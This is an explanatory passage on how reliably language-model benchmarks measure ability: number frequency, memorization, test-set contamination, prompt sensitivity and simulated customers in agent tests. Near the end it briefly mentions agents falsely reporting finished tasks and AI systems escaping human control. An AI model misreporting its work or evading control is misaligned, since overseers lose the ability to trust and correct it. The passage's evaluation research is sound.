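Small and round numbers tend to be both common in text and easy to multiply, so part of the performance gap may come from differences in difficulty, which the measure doesn't adjust for. Comparing 24 with 23 avoids the problem of size, but 24 has many divisors and 23 is prime, so they may still differ in difficulty.

Later researchers have tried to separate models' difficulties with arithmetic from their difficulties with reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that tests models on altered versions of school mathematics problems. The researchers score each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so a question containing 8 and 400 scores about 0.9 + 2.6 = 3.5. They then test whether a model does worse on the altered versions after allowing for this score. They suggest that large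 numbers might cause errors because models split them into more pieces and because such numbers are rarer in training data. The score therefore combines size and frequency, and cannot show which one matters.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no clear, consistent advantage for common numbers. But it tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and it estimated frequency from the models' internal values rather than by counting words in the training data. It is therefore weak evidence about a model that answers arithmetic questions. A direct test would change how often certain numbers appear in the training text, retrain the model and compare the results. Razeghi and colleagues recommend this kind of research.

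### Memorized answers or general methods

Even if frequency does cause the gap, the model need not be memorizing answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal workings of four models, including GPT-J, and found many small components that each respond to a simple pattern. In Llama 3 8B, the model the team studied most closely, one component activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, it combines with other components to favor 158. The team concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a store of memorized sums. A model might learn more of these heuristics for common numbers, which would produce a frequency gap, but the team did not test this.

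*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI also trained on the Pile. The team counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer appear together in the Pile. Larger models generally did better where the counts were higher, on all four kinds of task. But the team notes that more relevant text could help a model to generalize as well as to memorize, so they checked how closely the models' probabilities followed the counts. The match was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad test of knowledge and not significant for translation. As models grew, memorization increased only on the trivia questions. The evidence on mathematics is thinner, because the Pythia models solved under 5% of the school problems and the team had to score how closely their working resembled a reference solution.

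Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which training documents had influenced particular answers. They used two Cohere models, 40 factual questions, 40 mathematical ones and a sample of 5 million documents. The answer appeared in a question's 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence the answers to the others, and many of the most influential documents showed how to calculate a slope in code or formulas.

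This is good evidence against the view that models only look up answers, at least for these tasks. But Ruis and her co-authors chose kinds of mathematics on which the models already scored at least 80%, whereas GPT-J got most multiplications wrong. A model may have learned a method for one task but not another.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is different from the term-frequency effect. A test item such as "What is 23 times 18? 414" is contaminated if it appears in the Pile. An item that doesn't appear there may still be easier for the model because the Pile contains the number 23 often. The two problems can overlap, since a count of how often 23 appears near 414 would include any copies of the test item.

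In January 2023 Singh gave another interview about the state of the field. The show notes for The TWIML AI Podcast's *AI Trends 2023* (2023) list the term-frequency study among the papers for discussion. Singh told Murray that one of the highlights was the "increasing reliance of LLMs on 'clean' pre-training data" and on supervised data, meaning solved examples of tasks. He was describing how developers build models and did not accuse them of training on test questions. But training on solved examples changes what a few-shot test measures. OpenAI's researchers had already acknowledged in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they could not tell whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training.

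Later that year Singh and 12 co-authors searched for test questions directly. For *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), they built tools for counting and searching text in ten large training collections. They looked for the test sets of 82 benchmarks in four of the collections and found no sign of 67. For eight of the other 15, more than half of the test items appeared in RedPajama, a collection built to reproduce the training data of Meta's Llama. RedPajama contained every item of COPA, a test of cause and effect.

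Elazar and colleagues counted an item as contaminated if all parts of the question appeared in one document, whether or not the answer did. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that if the answers are in the training data too, the model can copy them, which makes the test set unsuitable for measuring performance. Contamination estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks and on what counts as a match. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), which chose a matching rule for each benchmark, found that around half or more of the items in 4 of 13 benchmarks were contaminated in the Pile.

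Searches for exact wording miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

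The team then measured how much such duplicates raise scores. They trained models on reworded items from half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, mixed with other data at a realistic rate of 4 in 10,000. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points, although the models had seen no versions of those items. The models had become better at MuSR questions in general. In a similar experiment, scores on a related set of detective puzzles did not improve, but the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them. The team also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows that duplicates can raise a score, not that Olmo 3's own MuSR score is too high.

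### Contamination in late 2026

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four base models (models that developers release for others to train further). The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. One of its programming solutions repeated a misspelling from the original, "examble".

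The team counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Model | Leaked items in HumanEval, a programming test (%) | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3 | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
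| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1 | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. It might have solved some of the leaked problems even if it had not seen them, and the method cannot detect a leaked problem that the model never writes out, so the adjusted average is not ERNIE's true score. Hy3 and DeepSeek, however, score well with little sign of leakage.

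The team also found signs of leakage in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that works as an agent. In 9 of 63 tasks, it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. This evidence is less direct, because an automatic judge identified the rules and a model could have guessed some of them. For example, in one task the model listed the singing ranges that the grader would check, but harmony textbooks contain standard ranges for each voice.

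### ChatGPT as a "guessing engine"

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Singh began explaining language models to the public. He told Murray that the marketing of ChatGPT had not made clear how it works, and that users need to understand "what it cannot do". He called ChatGPT a "very sophisticated guessing engine" in an interview with *Popular Mechanics*, which Murray summarizes in *Singh Gives the Lowdown on ChatGPT in Popular Mechanics Article*. He explained that it responds to users by guessing what a correct answer looks like, not by "actually looking up the answer".

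The phrase fits how developers pretrain a model to predict words, and it contradicts the podcast hosts' idea that models only repeat what they have memorized. But it doesn't explain how a model guesses. A model could guess the next number in a sum by using the frequency of nearby words, applying a collection of rules or carrying out the calculation.

Singh goes further in the abstract of his talk *How Language Models Work (and That’s Why They Don’t)*, where he writes that "this very paradigm of language modeling also introduces fundamental limitations", but he does not specify them there. Predictions of this kind have a mixed record. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto (2026) discuss a 2020 paper on whether language models can learn meaning. After GPT-2 failed to complete "3 + 5 =" correctly, the paper claimed that such a sum was beyond "any pure language model". GPT-3 and later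 models add well, and according to the notes this is not memorization, though very long sums and division still cause trouble without a calculator.

A much stronger example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis had gone unproved since 1859, so Claude cannot have recalled a known answer. It may well have drawn on methods from published mathematics, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

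The proof rules out the claim that language models can only repeat memorized answers. It doesn't show how much of ERNIE's 100% score on HumanEval came from recall, since a model able to solve new problems can still score higher on a test whose answers it has seen. To find that out, researchers have to search the training data or write new questions. Few outsiders can search the data of the leading commercial models, because companies such as OpenAI and Google have disclosed little about it, as Elazar and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

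## How prompts and simulated users change scores, and who should test

A model's score depends on how the tester asks the questions, even when none of them appear in its training data. Singh and four co-authors measured the size of this effect for GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). Anyone who writes a few-shot prompt has to choose its format, the solved examples and their order, and they varied each in turn.

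### How a prompt tilts the answer

In one test, GPT-3 was given four sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and then had to label new ones. In a small version with 2.7 billion parameters, changing the order of the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%. With one example of each label, swapping the two cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Larger models and longer prompts did not reliably solve the problem.

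Zhao and colleagues identified three biases behind this:

- **Majority label bias:** GPT-3 favors answers that appear often in the prompt.
- **Recency bias:** it favors answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then one negative, it labeled nearly 90% of new sentences negative.
- **Common token bias:** it favors words that are common in its pretraining data. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

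### Correcting the probabilities

Together these biases usually shift GPT-3's probabilities toward one answer, so the team measured the shift and reversed it. To measure it, they kept the prompt but replaced the new sentence with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would rate "N/A" 50% positive and 50% negative. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 rated it 61.8% positive.

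The correction is

**q** = softmax(**Wp** + **b**),

where **p** lists the model's probabilities for the possible labels and **q** the corrected ones. The team set **b** to zero and made **W** a diagonal matrix that divides each label's probability by the probability the same label received for the content-free input. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing their order.

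Suppose GPT-3 rates a new review 55% positive and 45% negative. Without correction, its answer is "positive". The correction gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the answer becomes "negative". With this prompt, a review now needs a positive rating above 61.8% to count as positive.

The table shows results for the largest GPT-3 given four solved examples. Each entry gives the average accuracy over five random sets of examples, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varied between sets.

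| Task | Accuracy before correction (%) | Accuracy after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic of a news story | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| TREC, type of question | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| CB, whether one text entails another | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| DBPedia, topic of an encyclopedia entry | 84.6 ± 5.8 | 86.9 ± 4.0 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
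| LAMA, recalling facts | 62.0 ± 2.4 | 61.8 ± 2.9 |

The correction helped most on the tasks where accuracy had varied most, and did nothing for LAMA. It also requires access to the model's probabilities. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, points out that such fixes leave the model unchanged, so the sensitivity returns once people stop applying them.

### Newer models and rigid scoring

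Developers now train models on instructions in many wordings, which should make the models less sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that it has, and that much of the sensitivity other researchers report comes from rigid scoring. A scoring program that looks for one form of answer can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. The team tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and compared the usual automatic scoring with another language model's judgments of whether the answers had the right meaning.

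On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the automatic method compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 then ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A better scoring program can also make scores stable without a judge. Scores were already stable on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the program recognized equivalent expressions.

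This explains much of the variation in average scores, but an average can hold steady while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check 50 questions per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12. The share ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The team presents this as high agreement. But for the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the prompt, so someone who asks a question once could get a wrong answer because of how they worded it. Sadrieh's experiments with four models help explain the pattern, because a wording that worked well for some questions worked badly for others.

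In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a language model as judge from the start and still found many changed answers. They reworded each problem about 20 times and kept only the versions that another model classified as having the same answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 93.4% of school mathematics problems right in their original wording, but 38.2% right in every wording. The second figure is less bad than it looks, because a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all 20 only 36% of the time. The team also didn't have people check the rewordings, a step that exposed many false alarms in earlier invariance tests, and it tested only open models with up to 34 billion parameters.

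For stronger models, the evidence depends on what the tester changes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts: a plain request, a detailed prompt that cast the model as an expert instructor, and an order to reply with one letter. The choice of prompt made no significant overall difference to any model's score, and GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% each time. However, scores that high leave little room for variation, and Ku changed the instructions but not the questions.

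In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta added typos, spacing errors, stray punctuation and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful change to individual words or letters lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look weaker than it is. But longer reasoning does not always protect a model from typos. In a test with a sample size of 100, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points in its "thinking" mode, more than in its standard mode.

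So testers who use clean questions and a good scoring method to compare strong models don't need to worry much about how they word the instructions. But the resulting scores are less reliable for predicting how a model handles messages that customers type in a hurry.

### A language model as the customer

Many current benchmarks test an agent in conversation with a customer. Hiring people to play the customer is slow and expensive, so developers usually use a second language model, called the simulated user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether this model is a good substitute for people. Singh is one of the five authors, and three of the others are researchers at the AI company Cohere.

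They used the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an online shop. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent looks up orders and changes them in a database. It succeeds if the database ends in exactly the expected state and its replies contain all the required information.

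First, the team kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated user. Over all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate may have been higher with Sonnet 4.5 because it is more capable or because it saw τ-Bench in training, but the team could not tell which.

Then people played the customer. The team recruited about 40 participants for each of nine groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, except for one group of 22. Each person completed four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the team had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and had picked three tasks at each of six levels of success, from 0% to 100%. They compared people with the simulated user by the calibration error

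ECE = Σ *wᵢ* |*sᵢ*(human) − *sᵢ*(simulated)|,

where *sᵢ* is the agent's success rate at level *i* and *wᵢ* is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose half of the conversations are at a level where the agent succeeds 0% of the time with simulated users and 30% with people, and half at a level where it succeeds 60% and 40% of the time. The overall rates are close, at 30% and 35%, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 points.

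With US participants, GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time, with a calibration error of 15.1 points. With simulated users, it succeeded 50.0% of the time on the same 18 tasks, an overall gap of about 5 points. The figures of 67.0% to 75.9% cover all 115 tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. The differences between groups of people were larger than the 5-point gap.

| Participants | Success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
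|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The gap between the two US dialects remained significant after the team controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. Dialect may not fully explain the US gap, because the team recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and only Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

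Simulated customers also used polite phrases in 39.2% of turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. When the team examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, who more often caused the failure themselves. A developer who relied on the simulation would spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on helping it handle confused or incomplete requests.

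### How far the result reaches

Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one agent, GPT-4o, in one domain and one language. The human study also used only 18 tasks, three at each level.

Part of the calibration error is also likely to be chance, because the team used the same five runs to sort the tasks into levels and to represent the simulated user's results. A task that the agent completes half the time will fail five times in a row about 3% of the time, so some tasks probably landed in the 0% level by bad luck. Those tasks would look easier in any repeat, whoever played the customer. Likewise, some tasks at the 100% level would look harder. This matches the team's finding that simulated users underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on easy ones. The gap between dialects does not have this problem, because it compares people with people.

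Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study at about the same time, reported in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. It covered 451 people, 31 simulated users and all 165 τ-Bench tasks, which include airline bookings, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated customers made the agent's job easier by volunteering more information. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, while GPT-4o, as a simulated user, did so in 1.0%. A simulated customer might open with a name, an email address and an order number, where a person would just ask for help with a return.

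This team graded each task's difficulty by averaging over all the simulated users, which reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky runs. When GPT-4o played the customer, its calibration error was then 9.6 points, while separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1. By this measure alone, GPT-4o was almost as good a stand-in as another group of people. But its conversation was much less lifelike, so a simulated user can produce about the right success rate without behaving like a real customer.

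Both studies also use τ-Bench's automatic scoring. In Zhou's study, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of those it marked as successes. Software errors can also distort scores. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that the testing program for an earlier τ-Bench study had been reading the database after the benchmark had filled it with the correct solution. Fixing this lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first. The error was in Chen's own program and doesn't affect the benchmark's standard software.

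Better simulated users may close some of the gap, but giving them simple instructions has had mixed results. When Seshadri's team told the simulated customer to be less polite, calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and worsened for speakers of Standard American English. Training them has worked better so far. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a small model trained to imitate users scored 80.2 out of 100 on a version of Zhou's lifelikeness index, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 91.8 for people.

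A poor simulation may also distort comparisons less than it distorts absolute scores. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), an agent did better with each of four simulated users than it did alone, though by different amounts. All four were language models, so they could share the same faults. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds. This seems sensible, provided that the people include those the simulation represents worst.

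### Who should test, and for what

A company that tests its agent only with polite simulated customers may never notice that the agent serves some groups badly. Singh called for outside testing well before this study. In 2022, when the public could try Google's chatbot model LaMDA only in limited demonstrations, he said there should be more discussion of how Google was making it safe and testing it, "so outsiders can contribute to those efforts". UC Irvine's *Google Has a Plan to Stop Its New AI From Being Dirty* quotes the remark from *Wired*.

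*Brittlebench* is a current example of outside testing, since Meta's researchers tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and released their code for others to use. But Meta develops competing models, so outside testers are not always disinterested. Testing a finished product also does not let outsiders take part in the developer's own safety work, which Singh had asked Google to allow.

Singh has also objected to some of the risks that researchers choose to study. In June 2023 he said that devoting resources to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) and its long-term effects was "taking away from the problems that actually matter", by which he meant the harm that AI's failures were already doing. UC Irvine's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* (2023) quotes this from *Popular Science*.

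Researchers who put severe future risks first have a strong reply. A developer can correct a shop assistant's mistakes after customers complain, but people might be unable to correct a system that has escaped their control. Tests for such a danger take years to develop and have to exist before it arises. Singh and his co-presenters reasoned similarly in a 2021 tutorial on adversarial examples, warning that good average performance can hide a rare, disastrous error.

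The reply does not refute his claim about resources, which depends on whether money and researchers would otherwise go to work on present failures. His quoted remarks give no figures on that. The two kinds of work can also overlap. For example, testing whether an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task is useful to a shop today and to anyone worried about deception by more capable systems.

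By 2025 Singh had a commercial interest in one answer to unreliable models, which is to specialize each model for a particular use. He co-founded Spiffy, now called Envive, a startup that builds AI shopping assistants for retailers and raised about $6 million in its first year. In 2025 its website listed him as chief technology officer. In UC Irvine's *AI for Personalized Brand Engagement*, he said he had been frustrated to see people use "one giant LLM to do everything for everyone". He argued that a company can better control a specialized model's behavior, for instance to keep what it tells customers within legal limits.

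The argument is plausible, because a model with a narrower job has fewer situations to get wrong and is easier to test. The *MIMESIS* result is one case where a small specialized model beat a much more general one, though at imitating customers rather than serving them. In the interview, Singh doesn't compare Spiffy's assistants with a general model given good instructions. A convincing comparison would give both systems the same tasks with the same range of real customers, and someone other than Envive would run it.
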